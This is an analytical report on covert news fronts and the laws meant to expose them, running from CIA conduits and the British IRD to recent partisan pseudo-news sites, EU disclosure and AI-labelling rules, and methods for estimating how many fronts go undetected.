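The exposure of the CIA's conduits, which began with Patman's inquiry, led to a limit on the government's own covert funding. President Johnson appointed a committee under Nicholas Katzenbach, the second-ranking official at the State Department, and accepted its main recommendation in March 1967. As Langbart, an archivist at the US National Archives, summarises it, no federal agency should covertly fund an American educational or private voluntary organisation, directly or indirectly.

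The ban did not require any reporting, so outsiders could not check whether agencies obeyed it. It also did not cover businesses, so the CIA could keep running Forum World Features, its Delaware company.

Earlier that month Ryan, a New York congressman, had introduced two bills that went further. The first would have barred the CIA from paying any publishing or broadcasting organisation incorporated in the United States, which would probably have covered Forum. The second would have required tax-exempt bodies to publish their sources of income, and any that wilfully failed to file, or filed a fraudulent report, would have lost their exemption. The Farfield Foundation would then have had to name its real funders or risk losing the status that made it a believable patron.

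Neither bill became law.

### Ofcom and CGTN

Broadcasters in Britain need a licence from the regulator Ofcom, and the company that holds it must have editorial control of the channel. A political body may not control the licence holder. Ofcom can therefore ask who chooses a channel's programmes, and can take the channel off the air if it isn't the licence holder.

In February 2021 Ofcom withdrew the licence of CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel. Star China Media Limited held the licence, but Ofcom found that it only distributed the channel and had no editorial responsibility for it. CGTN's owners asked to transfer the licence to China Global Television Network Corporation. Ofcom refused, partly because the application lacked crucial information and partly because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that company.

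Most viewers could find out that CGTN was Chinese state television, so it was not a front. But Ofcom's case against it is a good example of a regulator testing a statement about control without having to prove that any programme was false. A month after the penalty, the French regulator accepted that CGTN fell under French jurisdiction because of its satellite arrangements, which gave the channel a legal route back to British viewers under a European broadcasting convention.

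British websites need no such licence. Nor do French ones, and the 13 sites that French investigators say CGTN managed were websites.

### Advertising archives and One Nation

Meta and Google have published archives of political advertising since 2018, after Russian operatives bought Facebook advertisements during the 2016 American election. Each entry names the person or group that the advertiser says paid for the advertisement. No federal law requires these archives in the United States, so they depend on company policy there.

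In August 2026 they led reporters to at least six websites run by One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC supporting Republican Senate candidates. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* names the Alaska Navigator, Maine Policy Updates, Ohio Pulse, Iowa Voice, Peach State Post and New Hampshire Daily. All six covered states with important Senate races. The Alaska Navigator called itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier" and published articles praising the state's Republican senator, Dan Sullivan. One article credited him with leading efforts against fentanyl trafficking, but its only evidence was his vote for a bill that 83 other senators also supported.

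The Alaska Navigator's domain dates from 20 March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January. The site's source code showed that someone had added the article with FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy content. An article dated earlier than its site's domain can also have an innocent explanation, such as a move from an older address.

The site disclosed its owner in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. One Nation's advertisements on Meta named One Nation as the payer but did not mention that it owned the site they linked to. A reader could therefore click through to the "independent" outlet without realizing that One Nation owned it.

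This appears to be lawful. Federal rules require a clear disclaimer on the public websites of registered political committees, but One Nation is a nonprofit, so it may not have been required to include even the faint line. One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting the sites on Meta's platforms, less than half a percent of the more than $70 million it gave the Senate Leadership Fund in the same election cycle.

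Even a reader who found the faint line would not have learned whose money it was. The Senate Leadership Fund must name its donors, but one of them, One Nation, does not have to name its own.

Publicity did not stop the method. Three weeks later, *Senate GOP’s fake news website falsely links Democrat to murder* (Legum, 2026) reported that the Senate Leadership Fund controlled another "independent" site, The North Carolinian. The site had published an article linking a murder to the prison policies of Roy Cooper, a former governor of North Carolina, without mentioning that both the murder and the suspect's earlier imprisonment were in South Carolina. The super PAC was promoting the article with Meta ads.

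Democrats have used such sites too. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) reports that in their advertisements, candidates cited articles from the Democratic network mentioned earlier, which made partisan attacks look like news.

An archive is less useful if outsiders don't recognize the payer's name. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* used Meta's archive to show that the California Courier had spent more than $80,000 since 2021 on advertisements about politics and social issues. The site did not disclose an owner, but reporters linked it to the Lincoln Media Foundation, a conservative group, partly because one of the site's writers described himself as a content creator for the foundation. Several similar sites disclosed that they were Lincoln Media projects, but only deep in their privacy policies.

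Archives also miss fronts that reach people without advertising, as the 37 pro-Democratic sites that Huo reported on did through ChatGPT.

### The European rules in December 2026

The European Union has gone further than the United States in requiring publishers to identify themselves. Four sets of duties now apply.

| Rule | Applies since | Main duty | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 6 | 8 August 2025 | Media companies publish their legal name, contact details and owners | People who do not publish professionally; promotional material |
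| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | 8 August 2025 | Very large platforms let media companies declare their independence and their use of AI | Any publisher that chooses not to declare; smaller platforms |
| Regulation on political advertising | 10 October 2025 | Political advertisements name their sponsor | Editorial content that nobody has paid for |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Publishers label AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Text with human review and a responsible publisher; personal use; most product advertising |

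Article 6 of the European Union's Media Freedom Act applies most directly to fronts. It requires a media company to name its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and any owner, including a state, with enough shares to influence its strategy. The company must also disclose what it earns from state advertising and from advertising by foreign public authorities. National authorities must collect this information in databases. If the six One Nation sites had been European media companies, a faint line at the foot of the page might not have met the requirement to make ownership "easily and directly accessible".

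The Act's definition of a media company could exclude some covert outlets, because it covers only people and organisations that provide a media service professionally and publish as an economic activity. The operator of a site with no advertisements or subscriptions might claim that it is somebody's promotional material, which the Act leaves out. A regulator could reply that the operator's payments make the site a business, but would need evidence of those payments. Article 17 lets regulators coordinate action against outlets based outside the EU, but it does not give them a foreign owner's name.

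Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, a media company can declare to a very large platform that it discloses its owners, is independent of governments and political parties, and does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. In return, the platform must normally explain any planned removal or restriction and allow 24 hours for a reply. Platforms must publish the declarations, so a front that lied would leave a public statement for investigators to disprove. Platforms can also reject a declaration. *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (European Commission, 2026) explains how the system should work. The Act itself sets no fine for a false declaration.

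#### The exception for edited AI text

Article 50 of the AI Act requires a publisher to tell readers if AI generated or altered a text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The publisher does not have to do this if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets this exception strictly. The reviewer must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, nor is having a second AI system edit the text. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find, although the publisher may list a function, such as editor-in-chief, instead of a person. Courts may interpret the Act differently from the Commission.

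The Wire by Acutus did not name its editors, and its reviews typically took under a minute, so it would have had difficulty meeting this standard if it had published for Europeans after August. Le Fil IA seems to comply without needing the exception because it tells readers that nobody checked its articles.

The rule does not require publishers to label anything they published before 2 August 2026. It also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because the summary does not count as published. A person who reads a front's message in a chatbot's answer therefore gets no label under this article.

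Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to add marks that software can read. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This grace period has ended, and it never applied to publishers.

A more basic limit of Article 50 is that its labels show how an article was produced but not who paid for it. A front could label every article as AI-generated, comply fully, and still hide its operator.

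### Enforcement since 2025

Disclosure laws are of little use if nobody checks the disclosures, and the United States has narrowed its enforcement. In a memo of 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and section 951 only for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. The memo also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and, according to Mondaq's *Is the Bondi Memorandum Dead?*, told the FARA Unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

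Other federal teams have closed or shrunk. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had published reports on Russian and Chinese media operations, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its mandate. In April 2025 the department shut the smaller office that had replaced it. That August the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on such operations.

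Prosecutions continued, and in May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* summarises the allegation that he took millions of dollars to lobby for Venezuelan interests without registering. But in October the Justice Department halted its case against a former CIA analyst whom it had accused of secretly helping South Korea, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. Neither case concerned a news outlet. Wang's did, and it fits the memo fairly well because Chinese officials gave her direct orders. It is less clear whether prosecutors would now bring a case like Tenet Media, in which the main evidence was payments from a state broadcaster.

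A presidential memorandum of September 2025 also redirected FARA enforcement towards non-governmental organisations and Americans with close foreign ties. This could expose some real conduits, but it could also burden critics of the government who have nothing to hide. Rantanen's objection to the trials of the 1940s, that new laws limited free speech, applies here too.

In September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded foreign agents of the penalties for breaking disclosure law, and Wiley's lawyers thought more cases might follow. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department intends to finish new rules, including clearer ones on how agents should label digital material. The department also expects to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms rely on.

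An EU law meant to make political advertising more transparent has in some ways made it less so. Google and Meta judged the law too difficult to comply with and stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before it took effect in October 2025. Google also removed years of European entries from its political advertising archive. The EU's Digital Services Act still requires very large platforms to keep a general archive of advertisements, but only until a year after each one last ran, so a researcher studying a front that advertised in 2022 may find nothing. Political advertisements that still get through on Google's and Meta's platforms also lack the sponsor information that an open sale would have produced.

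### Which duties survive automation

A duty on owners or payers applies no matter who or what writes the articles. Article 6 still requires a European media company to name its owners if software produces everything it publishes. One Nation's name would still have appeared in Meta's archive if software had written the whole Alaska Navigator. The Katzenbach policy would also apply to covert funding of an American charity's automated magazine.

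FARA and section 951 are more vulnerable because both depend on an agent in the United States. Much of Wang's work for U.S. News Center was pasting in articles, making small changes and reporting the number of views. Software can do all of that from Beijing, which may leave nobody in California with a duty to notify the Attorney General. Automation would have helped RT less with Tenet Media, because RT was paying for commentators who already had large audiences. The foreign-agent laws should remain useful where an operator needs an American's reputation, contacts or bank account, but less so where it only needs somebody to run a website.

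Editors' legal duties are harder to apply when a publication has no human editor. The Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of what a service publishes. If software picks every article, the person who wrote its instructions presumably has that control, but no European court seems to have decided the point. Ofcom's question to Star China Media would still apply, because the regulator could ask who can change the instructions.

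Labels on AI text depend on the publisher's honesty. A publisher that already conceals its owner has little reason to admit that AI writes its articles, so honest sites will carry most of the labels. A missing label does not show that a person wrote or even reviewed an article.

The rule may still be useful after someone has found a suspicious site by other means. Any person can complain to a national authority under the AI Act, without knowing who the operator is or proving that the articles are propaganda. The authority can then ask the publisher to show that a human reviewed the articles. The missing disclosure is easier to prove than the purpose behind it, as with Bookniga's registration statement.

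The penalty may not deter a small front. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two applies. A small company with a turnover of €100,000 faces a fine of at most €3,000, and one with almost no revenue faces almost no fine. Under the EU's usual definition, a company generally does not count as small or medium-sized if a public body controls at least a quarter of its capital or votes. But to apply the higher limit to a state's front on that ground, the authority would first have to establish that the state controls it.

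## Estimating how many fronts go unnoticed

Most of what we know about covert fronts comes from those that were caught. Accountants misfiled tax forms for the CIA's foundations, Haimai left its AdSense ID on two of its sites, and Dark Clark's operators typed their reports into ChatGPT. An operator who made no such mistake would probably be missing from the record. Because of this selection problem, the known cases cannot show how common the mistakes are.

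One way to check is to find an operator whose files later became public, whether or not anyone caught it at the time. The best available case is the British Foreign Office's Information Research Department (IRD).

### What the British files contained

*UK "Black" Productions*, by the historian Rory Cormac, uses files declassified in 2019 and 2020 to study about 350 IRD operations from 1951 to 1975. In each, the IRD either forged a real organisation's documents or published in the name of a group it had invented. Most of the claims were broadly accurate but attributed to false sources. Many operations were single leaflets, so 350 is not a count of fronts, though some of the invented groups published for years.

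The IRD's favourite front was the International Committee for the Investigation of Communist Front Organisations, which existed to expose other fronts. It claimed offices in eight cities, described its work as "entirely impartial" and posted 500 to 1,000 copies of each bulletin to universities, student groups and newspapers.

| Name | What it was | Active | What people noticed at the time | How the British role came out |
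|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Committee | Invented think tank, at least 20 bulletins | 1959–68 | Tunisian and Turkish media repeated its claims | Files declassified in 2019–20 |
| Freedom for Africa Movement | Invented African group, about 40 leaflets | 1960–69 | Kenyan newspapers reported a leaflet | Files declassified in 2019–20 |
| Novosti bulletins | At least 11 forgeries of a Soviet news agency | 1965–72 | Moscow denied at least one | Files declassified in 2019–20 |
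| Ampersand | Publisher of anti-communist books | 1950s–70s | A partner publisher said it knew of no government link | *The Observer*, 1978 |
| Lion Features | News agency | By 1972, into the 1980s | Dozens of newspapers used it | Files released later |

People often noticed something was wrong but blamed the wrong country. In 1965 the IRD issued a violent leaflet from an invented pro-Chinese group, the People's Front of East Africa, in support of the Kenyan politician Oginga Odinga. President Kenyatta blamed the Chinese, the Chinese called it a forgery, and Odinga suspected the CIA. Cormac's *Techniques of Covert Propaganda* describes a 1956 British pamphlet that imitated an Egyptian government leaflet about oil. Officials in the United States, Britain's closest ally, recognised it as black propaganda but could not identify the source.

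The Soviet Union forged a Freedom for Africa Movement leaflet that accused the CIA of bribing African politicians. In SpyCast's *Smears, Fakes & Phantoms* (2026), Cormac recounts that the IRD cited the accusation in its next leaflet as proof that the movement was not a Western organisation.

Outsiders sometimes detected these operations without establishing who ran them. Cormac gives no example of anyone publicly tracing one to Britain with evidence while the programme was running.

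However, the IRD noted a press reaction to only about 10% of its operations. The programme may have stayed hidden partly because most of it had too little effect to prompt an investigation. If that is typical, unnoticed fronts could be numerous and still matter less, on average, than the exposed ones. But Lion Features stayed hidden while many newspapers were printing its articles, so some unnoticed fronts may have reached many readers.

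### What reporters found in 1978

*The Guardian* exposed the IRD in January 1978, and *The Observer* followed two days later. *How the FO waged secret propaganda war in Britain* (Fletcher, Brock and Kelly, 1978) revealed that the department had secretly subsidised a magazine for trade unionists and paid Ampersand's costs. Ampersand's accounts listed £89,670 in reimbursements over about a decade, and one of its directors confirmed where the money came from. The article did not mention the invented groups.

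Ampersand had accounts, a director whom reporters could call and business partners who remembered it. The International Committee had no real offices or staff, and most recipients could investigate only its name. Tracing funding works best on fronts that have money, so a history based on the 1978 articles would have made the IRD look like a secretly subsidised publisher.

The articles also reported that the department had closed. In Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament, a minister says the department's operation "was terminated on 30th April 1977". But Cobain (2026), in *Covert Operations*, found that its most secret unit carried on the next day as the Special Producer Unit, with fewer staff and the same methods. Lion Features soon had more than 150 customers for its English articles. If a customer called its supposed office in Munich, somebody answered. In December 1978 the foreign secretary,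 David Owen, warned the prime minister that the unit was large enough "to be a potential target for investigative journalists". The unit was still producing more than 600 items a year in 1984.

Historians missed this too. Cormac's study of the 350 operations says that the IRD's remaining black propaganda work passed to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. But in August 2026 he told SpyCast that the unit had "escaped almost unscathed" within the Foreign Office.

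The archive is still incomplete. Engelsberg Ideas' *Lessons from the Cold War's disinformation front* reports that the first IRD files reached the National Archives in 1995, but that the secret unit's papers seemed too sensitive to release until much later. The unit's last public annual report is for 1985, and the government has refused to release a file from that year about its future. MI6, which also ran black propaganda, has never officially released any post-war files. The IRD's record shows that fronts can run for years without anyone identifying the operator, but these gaps prevent an estimate of the proportion that do.

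### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals that hide. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on lists of websites.

Suppose that one team of investigators finds 120 fronts, a second team finds 90, and 30 are on both lists. A third of the second team's sites were therefore already on the first team's list. If the second team's sites are typical of all fronts, the first team must have found about a third of all fronts, which makes the total about three times 120. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ sites with m in common, the estimated total N is:

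N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360

The teams have seen 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different sites, so they have missed about as many as they have found. Even if every assumption holds, chance variation in the overlap gives a 95% range of roughly 270 to 440 for the total number of sites.

The method relies on four assumptions, each of which can fail badly: the teams work independently, every front is equally easy to find, the set of fronts does not change between the two searches, and everything on the lists really is a front.

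| What goes wrong | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|
| The second team copied 15 of the 30 shared sites from the first team's list | 360 | About 600 |
| Both teams mostly find the half of the fronts that share advertising IDs | About 220 | 360 |
| Half the sites close between the searches, and as many new ones open | 720 | 360 at any one time |
| The first list has 20 honest sites and the second has 15 others | 360 | 250 |

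In the first row, the second team independently found only 75 sites, 15 of which the first team had also found, so the estimate is 120 × 75 ÷ 15 = 600. For the second row, suppose that 180 of the 360 fronts share advertising IDs and are easy to find, while the other 180 do not and are hard to find. The first team finds 108 easy fronts and 12 hard ones, and the second finds 81 and 9. By chance, both teams will find about 49 of the same sites, nearly all of them easy, which gives an estimate of 120 × 90 ÷ 49, or about 220.

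These two errors are likely in practice, because investigators read one another's reports and search for the same tags and server addresses. Both errors make the estimate too low. Teams can avoid much of the problem by looking for different traces. But if fronts with one trace tend to lack the other, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

The estimate doesn't include fronts that neither team could have found. If another 1,000 fronts left none of the traces the teams looked for, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 360. Tang and colleagues used a related method on the Chinese paid-article network and estimated that they had found 66% to 90% of the accounts that name searches could reach, depending on the platform. They note that this estimate excludes accounts their searches couldn't reach.

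Networks also complicate the estimate. If the 30 shared sites all belong to one operator, and both teams found them through the same analytics tag, the overlap should count as one match rather than 30, and the range of 270 to 440 would be far too narrow. Counting operators would be better, but that requires working out which sites belong together, and too few operators may appear on both lists for a useful estimate.

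### Calling an honest outlet a front

Investigators could find more of the missing fronts by accepting weaker evidence, but they would then accuse more honest publishers.

In November 2016 the *Washington Post* reported on PropOrNot, an anonymous group that had listed more than 200 websites as spreading Russian propaganda, wittingly or not. Several of the sites objected, including Naked Capitalism, an American finance blog. The *Post* later added a note that it did not vouch for the group's findings about any individual outlet, and PropOrNot removed some sites from the list.

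Repeating a government's arguments is a much lower standard for listing a site than taking its money, but readers of such a list may not notice the difference. The publisher then has to answer an accuser whose own backers are unknown, and it cannot easily prove that it has no hidden sponsor. Even if it opens its accounts, a suspicious reader can say the real payments are somewhere else.

Secret funding does not always make an outlet a front either. BBC News' *How the UK secretly funded a Middle East news agency* reports that in the late 1960s the IRD persuaded Reuters to set up a reporting service in the Middle East, which the government secretly funded through the BBC. An authorised history had already disclosed the funding in 1992, according to The Business Standard's *Britain secretly funded Reuters in 1960s and 1970s*. Reuters' customers had reason to object to the subsidy, but calling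 the whole agency a British front would be misleading.

The same applies to newspapers that print an operator's articles. Progressive International reports that one journalist in Vienna placed 211 articles from the IRD's secret unit in Swiss outlets, including the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, in the year to September 1973. A careless investigator could have mistaken any of these outlets for a front. Similarly, Tang and colleagues' rule for finding accounts in the paid-article network also picked up 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content, and the researchers then set those outlets aside.

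Some accusations remain in dispute for decades. In December 1968 the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* and its weekly supplement published what they said were MI6 documents listing British journalists as agents and contacts. One of those named called it a "big joke". Brian Crozier, then director of Forum World Features, said it was "completely untrue". The story soon disappeared from the British press.

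In *Russia Accuses Fleet Street*, Stephen Dorril (2015) argues that the documents almost certainly came from George Blake, an MI6 officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, and that they were probably genuine. Other material from Blake has proved accurate, and later disclosures confirmed the identities of MI6 officers named in the documents. Without MI6's files, nobody can establish whether each journalist was listed correctly. A false listing could have ruined an innocent correspondent's reputation and put them in danger abroad. But if the list was accurate, the British press ignored a true story because it came from a Soviet propaganda campaign.

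### More sites and fewer archives

Automation makes both errors more likely. If the number of sites grows faster than the number of investigators, a smaller share of fronts will be investigated thoroughly.

Software can check many more sites, but then even a low error rate produces many false accusations. If a method wrongly flags one honest site in 1,000, it will probably flag none of 500 honest local papers, but about 100 of 100,000 honest sites. AI detectors are little help in clearing those sites because honest publishers use AI too.

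Short-lived sites are also harder to judge afterwards. Investigators could still read Entorno Diario and the South Florida Standard after they went offline because the Internet Archive had copies. An automated publisher can replace a site within days, possibly before any archive has saved it. If no copy exists, an investigator who hears about the site later can't tell whether it was a front, and an honest owner may have no evidence that it wasn't.

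Rapid turnover can also inflate the estimates. Two teams that search six months apart may have few sites in common because most of the first team's sites have gone offline. They could mistake the small overlap for evidence of a huge number of undetected sites.

A private operator's files may never become public. Historians could identify the people behind the International Committee half a century after its last bulletin because a government department kept and eventually released its paperwork. If a wealthy individual paid for the 37 American sites that promoted Democratic candidates, that person has no comparable duty to give the records to an archive.
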